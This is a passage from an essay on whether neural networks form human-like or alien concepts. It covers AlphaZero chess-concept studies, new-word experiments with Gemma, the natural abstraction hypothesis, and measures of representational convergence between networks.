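Researchers can test some of this in chess, because players have been naming its concepts for centuries and machines now play it better than any human. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network estimates how good each move in a position is and who will win, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. DeepMind trained the network from random weights, using only games that AlphaZero played against itself.

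McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, chose to study AlphaZero because it had no human games to copy. Earlier researchers had found human concepts in networks that learned from human text or from pictures with human labels, but those networks might merely have copied the concepts from that data.

The team looked for chess concepts in the network using probes, which are simple formulas for reading a piece of information from a network's activations. Each probe multiplies the numbers in an activation by weights and adds up the results. The team fitted the weights to up to 100,000 positions. The concepts ranged from whether a player has both bishops to how safe the king is, and they came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and from 116 definitions that the team wrote. For comparison, the team applied the same probes to the raw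 board and to the network before training. If a probe did much better on the trained network, training must have made the information easier to read.

AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts. The journal version of the study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), reports that many of the concept scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. The relative values of the pieces, estimated from how strongly each affected AlphaZero's assessment of a position, settled close to those in beginners' books. A system can therefore learn much of the human concept space for chess without any human examples, and one explanation is that the game itself favours these concepts.

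AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans, though. Players in the earliest recorded games nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later generations tried more and more alternatives. AlphaZero began with all the opening moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In one well-known opening, two runs gave about 90 per cent of their preference to one reply and two gave over 85 per cent to another. Human experts consider these replies about equally good.

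McGrath and colleagues also used a method that looks for recurring patterns in the activations without using a list of human concepts. They couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. These might be missing concepts, familiar ones in an unfamiliar form, or not concepts at all.

### Teaching the machine's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and humans lacked. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumed that a direction in the network's activations could represent it. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that its search had considered.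 They then looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a worse line. The vector therefore picks out something that is more present in the good line all the way through. (For plans that avoid something, the team reversed the inequality.) Among the vectors that met the condition, the method preferred those with small entries, most of them zero, so as to leave out irrelevant information.

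Many of the results were familiar concepts or fitted only a single position, so the team applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the best moves for a concept. They trained it on example positions for that concept and tested it on new ones. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
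- **Novelty.** The team fed games by grandmasters and games by AlphaZero through the network and extracted the main patterns in the activations for each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced its vector better than the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

Under 2 per cent of the candidates passed both. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of them. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

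| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange. The sacrifice works only because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen, but Schut and colleagues say the combination was new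 in such positions. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

If a new concept has to be made of unfamiliar parts, these probably don't qualify. But "gene" also combines older ideas, such as inheritance and a physical unit, and we count it as a concept because people can reuse it and reason with it. A more serious worry is that Schut and colleagues couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The players may have learned something broader, such as to distrust natural moves during a DeepMind study. Schut and colleagues mention this kind of priming and think it less likely with players who always look for surprising moves. They had compared the early version of AlphaZero with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions in place of the concepts, so the scores can't show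 whether the players learned the concept or something broader.

The novelty filter is also limited because it tests only whether a pattern shows up in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them. A player might have had the idea without getting the chance to use it, or might have rejected it as too risky against a human opponent.

### Why a failed probe does not reveal an alien concept

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, claim to have found alien concepts by a more direct method. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search, and trained probes to detect six human concepts in its layers, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, the better probes were right up to 85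 per cent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent on evenly divided examples. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's early layers represent chess in a human way and its deeper layers in an alien one.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse there, and the researchers take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns without understanding the concepts. They put the drop at 10 to 20 per cent, but their results vary more than that. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from about 84 to 72 per cent with one method, while accuracy for control of the centre fell by 1.5 to 5 points, depending on the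 method.

The lower scores in deep layers are a real finding, but they show only that a particular probe failed to detect a particular human concept. This failure has several ordinary explanations.

The network may no longer need the concept in its last layers. Those layers have to produce a move, and once the network has chosen one, it doesn't need a separate record of who controls the centre. The nerves that move a grandmaster's hand presumably don't represent knight outposts, but that is no reason to think the grandmaster has alien concepts. McGrath and colleagues found something like this in AlphaZero. A Stockfish measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces could be read from early layers but not from the end of the main part of the network, and it hardly affected AlphaZero's assessment of the position.

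A low score may also reflect a weakness in the probe. One of the three methods that Lomasov and colleagues used takes the activations for the whole input, which is 79 lists of 1,024 numbers, or 80,896 numbers for each position. This method uses the most information, yet it scored lowest on every concept in ordinary chess. Adding information can't have removed what was already there, so the problem was probably that the 1,500 ordinary chess positions from which the team drew its examples were too few for a probe with so many inputs to learn what to ignore. Low scores elsewhere may have a similar cause.

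The human definition may also be too crude. When McGrath and colleagues used a probe to predict Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's activations, some of the largest errors came from positions in which Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead in such positions, whereas Stockfish leaves this to a different part of the program. The probe failed there because Stockfish's formula leaves out the coming loss of the queen, which AlphaZero and a human player would both take into account.

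To show that a network has an alien concept, researchers have to find that concept, as Schut and colleagues tried to do. Failing to find a familiar concept in the network isn't enough.

### New words for machine concepts

If machines have concepts that we lack, we may need new words for them, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining some in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Their premise is that humans and machines divide up the world differently even where they seem to agree. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, because with the familiar one we are more likely to assume that the unit tracks exactly what we mean by sentiment.

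One objection to coining words for machine concepts is that we could describe any of them at length with existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are impractical, as they would be if we had no word for "house". This is a good reason to coin words, but their argument doesn't depend on any concept being impossible to express in English. They also distinguish being able to refer to a concept from understanding it.

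Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. Each training example contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word stands for, and an answer of that kind. For instance, all the answers might be a single sentence long.

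They then asked Gemma what the new word meant. To check its explanation, they replaced the word with the explanation in new requests and looked at whether the answers changed in the same way. The table gives the results for seven concepts. A score of 0 means the answers were like Gemma's usual ones, and 100 means they matched the training examples.

| Kind of answer | New word | Gemma's description | Gemma's best synonym |
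|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| A single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusing to answer | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

In an informal experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also shortened the median answer from Gemini, a larger Google model that had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

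"Lack" is an alien use of a word, but it stands for brevity, an old human concept. The other six concepts in the table are human too, since the researchers chose all seven and wrote instructions to produce the examples. A further experiment came closer to a machine concept. The researchers taught Gemma a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, a standard that no person had spelled out. A user can ask for such answers with the word without knowing what makes them more probable.

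Whether the user then has the concept depends on which theory from the previous section is right. For an atomist like Fodor, a reliable connection to the right property might be enough. On a conceptual role theory it isn't enough, because the user can't infer anything from the word. Nagel's nine-year-olds could learn to say "Maxwell's equations" and to ask an expert which equations those are, but we would still say they hadn't understood the equations.

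### What the evidence shows

The chess experiments provide some evidence of concepts that humans lack but can learn. The evidence is strongest for the concepts on which the grandmasters improved, but the study was small, with four players and about four puzzles per concept before and after teaching. The experiments with new words show that people can give a language model a word for a concept and get a usable description back, but most of these experiments used concepts that people already had.

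None of these studies shows that an unlearnable concept exists. The grandmasters' scores didn't improve on five concepts, but with so few puzzles a player could easily miss one or two more by chance. The search also favoured learnable concepts, because it kept only those that an early version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. The discarded candidates might have included a concept that no human could learn, but the researchers would have had no way to recognise it.

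Even with a larger study, it would be hard to show that a concept is unlearnable. One student who learns it proves that it is learnable, but however many students fail, another teacher, more time or a better explanation might have worked. The nine-year-olds could likewise fail at physics for centuries without finding out whether the subject was beyond them or they just hadn't found the right textbook.

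## Why would different minds arrive at the same concepts?

AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, possibly because the structure of chess leads learners to them. Some researchers think the structure of the world likewise leads even very different learners to form certain concepts, called natural abstractions.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, all of them moving. To predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, however, you need only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used this example in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 post that combines three claims:

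- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters far away.
- **Human compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Chaos is one reason to expect small summaries. Suppose some balls bounce around in a box without losing energy. Any uncertainty about their positions grows with every collision, and eventually you can't predict where a particular ball will be. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so these are all you can learn about the box's later state by observing it early on. They are also the kind of quantities that appear in the gas laws.

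Any of the three claims could be false while the others are true. For example, the world might have small summaries that people don't use, or people might use them while minds with other interests don't. Wentworth regards abstractability and human compatibility as empirical claims. For convergence, he hopes for theorems about which learners will acquire which abstractions in which environments.

In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that small summaries must be fairly common for science to work the way it does. A sled's speed could depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets consistent results. This is a good argument for abstractability but a weaker one for convergence, because all scientists so far have been human.

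### A theorem about translation

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. The agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model contains a latent variable, a quantity that the agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. A coin's bias is an example, since people see heads and tails but never the bias itself.

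A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. You can work out Λ from either observation alone.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and make the same predictions, giving the same probability to every combination of the two. It also assumes that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

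A natural latent is enough because Bob's latent mediates between the two observations, so it must contain everything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since either observation alone determines it. Bob's latent must therefore determine Alice's. A natural latent is also necessary. The assumptions allow Bob to use X₁ as his latent, and Alice's guarantee then holds only if X₁ determines her latent. Bob could equally have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

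Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and call the two batches X₁ and X₂. Before the first flip, every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the first batch contains 700 heads, the bias is probably within three percentage points of 70 per cent, and the second batch will probably give a similar estimate, so redundancy holds approximately. Mediation holds exactly, because once you know the bias, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. Redundancy requires long batches. If each batch were a single flip, the two would match only two times out of three.

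Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler quantity, the median of a batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails are in the majority. The two batches disagree about this less than 2 per cent of the time, nearly always because the bias is close to one half. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. In the approximate version of the theorem, the errors add up as follows:

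error in mediation + 2 × error in redundancy = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Suppose Alice thinks only about which side is in the majority, while Bob thinks about the bias. The theorem guarantees that Bob's concept determines Alice's with at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty left over, and a direct calculation gives about 0.04. Alice's concept doesn't determine Bob's, because "mostly heads" is compatible with a bias of either 60 or 90 per cent. Her concept satisfies redundancy but not mediation. If both agents had natural latents, each latent would determine the other.

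The guarantee doesn't ensure that Bob has a concept of bias, because he might have memorised all 1,000 flips in the first batch without thinking about bias. His latent would then be X₁, and somebody could calculate the bias from his memory, but Bob, like Block's table machine, would have the information without a reusable concept for it.

Wentworth and Lorell give plausible but informal reasons, which aren't part of the proof, to expect minds to form natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates, so a mind with limited memory can save space by remembering a coin's bias and forgetting the individual flips. It is also the largest latent that can be recovered from each observation alone, which is useful to a mind that can't depend on any single observation.

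Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The heights of a parent and a child are correlated, for example, but neither height is enough to work out what accounts for the correlation. The theorem therefore doesn't tell us whether "tree" or "debt" is a natural latent. Somebody would have to show that each concept meets both conditions.

### Three pressures on neural networks

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a case for convergence that is specifically about neural networks. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and Huh and colleagues think that networks trained on either will come to share a statistical model of that world. They describe three pressures in this direction:

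- **Many tasks.** A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on the shape of the ears. If it also has to predict what the animal eats and whether it will chase a ball, fewer representations will do. Learning to predict text involves a great many tasks at once.
- **Large capacity.** If there is a best representation, small networks may be unable to express it, and each may settle for a different approximation. Large networks are more likely to find it.
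- **A preference for simple solutions.** A large network could also fit its data in a needlessly complicated way. But training tends to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow stronger with size.

The argument depends heavily on the preference for simplicity. Without it, extra capacity would give networks more ways to differ. More tasks leave fewer acceptable representations, but the number left can still be very large. In the mind with ten concepts, for example, requiring a single inference eliminated all but about one rule in 10¹⁵⁴ and still left 10²⁹²⁸ rules.

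Huh and colleagues also propose something for networks to converge on. They imagine a world of separate events in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, so that pictures and descriptions contain the same information. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. In this imaginary world, the similarity that such a network assigns to a and b ends up equal, apart from a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

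PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose umbrellas and puddles each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, and appear together in 8 per cent. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 1 per cent. The ratio of these two rates is 8, and its logarithm to base 2 is 3. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on descriptions would both arrive at 3, because the frequencies are the same in the pictures and the descriptions.

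Real pictures and descriptions don't match up like this. Huh and colleagues note that no image easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They suggest that two networks can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. They also exclude systems built for a single purpose from their claim, because such systems may do better with shortcuts. And they acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

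*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the networks are converging to. How much they have converged is a separate question, and EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a team there that began by asking what the published similarity scores meant.

### Grue and gavagai

The same evidence can support different concepts. Nelson Goodman illustrated this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and is examined before some future date, such as 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and is not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. Our evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined on or after that date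 will be blue.

Goodman argued that "green" seems simpler than "grue" only because we start with "green" and "blue", and so need a date to define "grue". He introduced a second word, "bleen", which covers blue things examined before the date and green things that aren't. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

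So what counts as simple depends on the concepts one starts with. This is a problem for the third pressure Huh and colleagues describe, because networks of similar design may agree only because they share a standard of simplicity. Goodman explained our preference for "green" over "grue" by pointing out that people have often used "green" in successful predictions and have never used "grue". That explanation depends on a community's history, which would be different for Martians.

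Physics gives almost any creature a reason to prefer "green" to "grue", because a simple light meter can detect green, but a grue detector would also need a calendar and a record of what people had examined. This is only a partial answer, since it doesn't show that all learners agree about simplicity in less peculiar cases. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that neural networks seem less biased than human perception towards smooth responses, which is why a tiny change to a picture can alter a network's answer. The commenter added that a theorem about convergence might need assumptions about what the learner is trained to do or how it learns.

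In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist might translate this as "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "the same", which raises similar difficulties.

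Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to the rabbit case but not to the grue case. It requires both minds to make the same predictions, and people who project "green" expect different things after 2100 from people who project "grue". People who think in terms of rabbits and people who think in terms of undetached rabbit parts can agree on every prediction. If you know whether a rabbit is present, you also know whether undetached rabbit parts are, and vice versa, so the two are interchangeable as latents. That may be enough for most practical purposes, but Quine wanted to know which of these things the word refers to, and the theorem doesn't settle that.

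### Does the agreement come from the world or from the learners?

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, offers a less ambitious alternative to natural abstractions. It proposes that learners form similar concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments, but that the result may also depend on something they happen to share. The post compares this to sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which evolved similar bodies independently because the same laws of hydrodynamics apply to all fast swimmers. Their shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the sea too but have no backbone, look quite different.

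The most general pressure in the post is compression. An exact description of an apple's atoms would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but if you treat the apple as an object, a handful often suffices, such as its position and momentum. Every mind has limited resources, so every mind has a reason to think in terms of objects. Beyond that, agreement depends on what else the learners have in common:

| What aliens share with us | Concepts the post expects them to share |
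|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causes |
| Also a similar size and similar surroundings | Solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools, obstacles |
| Also the study of Earth or of human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

The senses matter too. According to the post, creatures that rely on sonar or smell would probably learn different abstractions from those that rely on sight. A commenter replied that they should still share many abstractions, though each would have some of its own. This seems right for a concept such as shape, which we can learn by sight or touch, but sonar can't detect colour.

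Whether an image classifier agrees with people can depend on its design. An ordinary classifier and a person usually agree about what is an apple, but an almost imperceptible change to the picture can make the classifier label it a toaster. Training on pictures alone had not been enough to produce human-like concepts. According to the post, Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, a picture of a cloud altered so that the classifier would label it a mountain had a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow.

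One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that wings evolved repeatedly because of the physics of flight, so convergence among learners and structure in the world are aspects of the same phenomenon. That is true of wings, but the squid example suggests that the world may explain only part of an agreement. Another commenter thought that the important pressures, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are nearly universal. The dispute is largely about whether these two pressures are enough to produce the same concepts, or whether learners must also have similar bodies, senses or designs.

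A version of Goodman's problem also came up in the replies. Colours that are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may not be close when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If concepts are clusters, then which concepts exist depends on the description. A defender of natural abstractions answered that the theory uses information, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. This answer partly works for the theorem. Relabelling the possible outcomes of X₁ affects neither condition, but Alice and Bob still have to agree on where X₁ ends and X₂ begins.

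In *An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality*, another LessWrong post from 2026, Margot Stakenborg accepts the mathematics of natural latents but disputes the broader hypothesis. She first challenges Wentworth's favourite example, a gas. Calculating a gas's entropy in classical physics requires dividing a continuous range of possible states into cells and counting them, and the laws of motion don't determine the size of the cells. This is correct, but it weakens the hypothesis less than she suggests. Making all the cells smaller adds the same amount to the entropy at every energy, and temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, so the temperature stays the same. A more unusual way of grouping the states might still favour other quantities.

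Stakenborg's point about scale is stronger. Physics has different theories for different scales, and they don't always fit together smoothly. For example, one theory treats light as rays and another as waves, but explaining the patterns where rays bunch together takes ideas from both. A mind that learned about the world at the scale of atoms or galaxies might therefore have little use for the concepts of gear and sled, even though it lives in the same universe.

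She also argues that AI systems may agree because they all learn from us. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras for the light that human eyes can see. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample because it didn't learn from human games, though humans invented chess.

A commenter on her post reported results from training one kind of network on data about which things occur near each other. When the network could memorise its texts, nothing it learned carried over to new ones, but when there was too much to memorise, it formed concepts that also worked on unseen novels. Shuffling the order of events removed 95 per cent of the signal. The same approach also found structure in data on gene activity, which is not text written for readers. The comment gives few details, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that having to compress the data matters, as well as where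 the data comes from.

### Trees and betrayal

Trees would exist without people. They are tall and woody, they burn, and they give shade, and a mind that knew some of these facts about a tree could often guess the rest. But the concept "tree" partly reflects a point of view. Trees have evolved many times, and an oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. A botanist interested only in ancestry would have little use for the category.

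The concept of betrayal depends much more on what humans are like. Any creatures that cooperate but can't check up on each other might need a concept of breaking a partner's trust. But human feelings and customs determine whether reading a friend's diary is a betrayal and whether an apology makes up for it. A solitary species might have no such concept until it met humans.

A mind that had to predict humans would have a good reason to learn the concept of betrayal. People who feel betrayed behave differently from people who have suffered the same loss by accident, and a mind that can't tell the two apart will predict them badly. A language model is in a similar position, because much of the text it learns to predict is about people. A concept can therefore depend on human nature and still pick out a real pattern for any mind that has to predict humans.

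One commenter on the May 2026 post made this distinction about "good". They doubted that different kinds of agents would all arrive at the human concept, but allowed that it might be natural for an agent trying to predict people. Another traced our moral instincts to the evolution of primates that live in large groups of mostly unrelated members, and thought intelligent social insects might not share our idea of "good". Someone else replied that instincts and concepts are different things. Humans understand complete egoism and complete altruism, for example, although they are neither complete egoists nor complete altruists.

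### The same concept by different steps

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the concept of a coin's bias, and both estimate it at 70 per cent after 1,000 flips. Alice counts the heads and divides by the number of flips, which takes a thousand small additions and one division. Bob keeps a probability for each of 101 possible biases, from 0 to 100 per cent, and revises them all after every flip, which takes more than 100,000 multiplications. Their concepts translate perfectly, and the theorem applies to them just as it would if they used the same method.

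The theorem is about which quantities an agent's model contains but leaves open how the agent calculates them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is likewise about which summaries minds use. Huh and colleagues treat a representation as a function from inputs to lists of numbers, and many different calculations can produce the same function. The objections from Goodman, Quine and Stakenborg also concern which concepts a mind has, not the order in which it thinks.

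If training favours simple procedures as well as simple concepts, that would limit the ways a mind might process information, but it could still leave more than one. For example, sorting cards by insertion and sorting them by merging are both simple enough to explain in a few sentences.

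## How closely do the concepts of neural networks match ours?

If the arguments for natural abstractions are right, separately trained networks should form similar concepts and share many of them with people. Since 2024 researchers have tested this by comparing networks' activations with each other, with people's judgements and with recordings of brain activity. The results depend a good deal on how they measure similarity.

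### Three measures on three items

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and compare the relations among the activations. They can't compare the activations number by number, because one network may use 768 numbers for a picture and another 4,096, and even networks of the same size can't be expected to store the same information in the same place. If one network takes pictures and the other takes text, researchers treat a picture and its caption as the same input.

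Suppose two tiny networks use a single number for each item:

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Network B | 12 | 11 | 16 |

Both networks put the cat and the dog one unit apart and the car four or five units away from them, even though the numbers look unrelated.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the order of the distances. In network A the distances are 1 for cat and dog, 4 for dog and car, and 5 for cat and car. In network B they are 1, 5 and 4. Cat and dog are the closest pair in both networks, but the order of the other two pairs is reversed. The rank correlation between the lists is 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order.

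Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how often two networks place the same items closest to each other, ignoring the exact distances. For each item, researchers list its k nearest neighbours in both networks and calculate the fraction that the lists share. For example, with k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in both networks and the dog's is the cat, but the car's is the dog in A and the cat in B. Two of the three items match, so the overlap is 0.67.

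Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how large the similarities are. Subtracting each network's average leaves −2, −1 and 3 for A, and −1, −2 and 3 for B. The formula is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the centred tables, with a row for each item and a column for each number in the activation. XᵀY multiplies every column of X by every column of Y and adds up the products, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With one column each, XᵀY is 2 + 2 + 9 = 13, and XᵀX and YᵀY are both 14, so CKA is 13² / (14 × 14) ≈ 0.86. Doubling all of a network's numbers, or rotating its space, leaves the score unchanged.

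The same two networks therefore score 0.5, 0.67 or 0.86, and none of these is the percentage of concepts they share. A score should also be compared with chance. With three items, each has only two possible neighbours, so guessing would produce a nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.5 on average.

### Agreement between networks

Huh and colleagues supported their 2024 hypothesis with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models, then counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours a vision network and a language model shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision networks, but the scores were low in absolute terms. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement and got 0.135 for one pair of networks, or between one and two shared neighbours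 out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, ICML 2026) showed that large networks can look similar simply because they are large. One reason is width, which is how many numbers each activation contains. When activations are wide and inputs are few, some numbers from one network vary with numbers from the other by chance. If two networks each produced 1,024 random numbers for each of 1,024 inputs, their CKA would be about 0.5. With 8,192 numbers per input, the width of the widest activations in the study, it would be about 0.9. Real activations are more orderly than this, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Nearest-neighbour overlap is largely unaffected, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, however wide the networks are.

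The other reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 have 384 possible pairs. Deeper networks have more, so their best score tends to be higher by chance alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and then recalculated the best score over all pairs of layers. After many shuffles they had a threshold that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

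(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, for example.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that measures only distances between close items showed no agreement after correction. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since two spaces with the same overall shape would also have the same neighbours.

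*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, so either change could explain the difference between the results. The paper therefore used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The score is the fraction of links that two trees share. In the example above, A's tree links the cat to the dog and the dog to the car, while B's links the cat to the dog and the cat to the car, so they share one link out of two.

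All 204 pairs of networks shared more links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally grew with the size of the networks. You and colleagues then counted a shared link (or a shared neighbour) for less if the two networks disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A) − log(length in B)| / τ)

The lengths in each network are first put on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link keeps 91 per cent of its value at τ = 1, 39 per cent at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

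| Strictness | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths ignored | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The advantage of larger networks shrank as the test became stricter, both for neighbours and for trees. This is more informative than the drop in scores, which any stricter test would cause. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

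The conclusion about distances seems sound, but the one about global structure is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so it largely records nearest neighbours. That probably explains why the two scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.968) across the 204 pairs.

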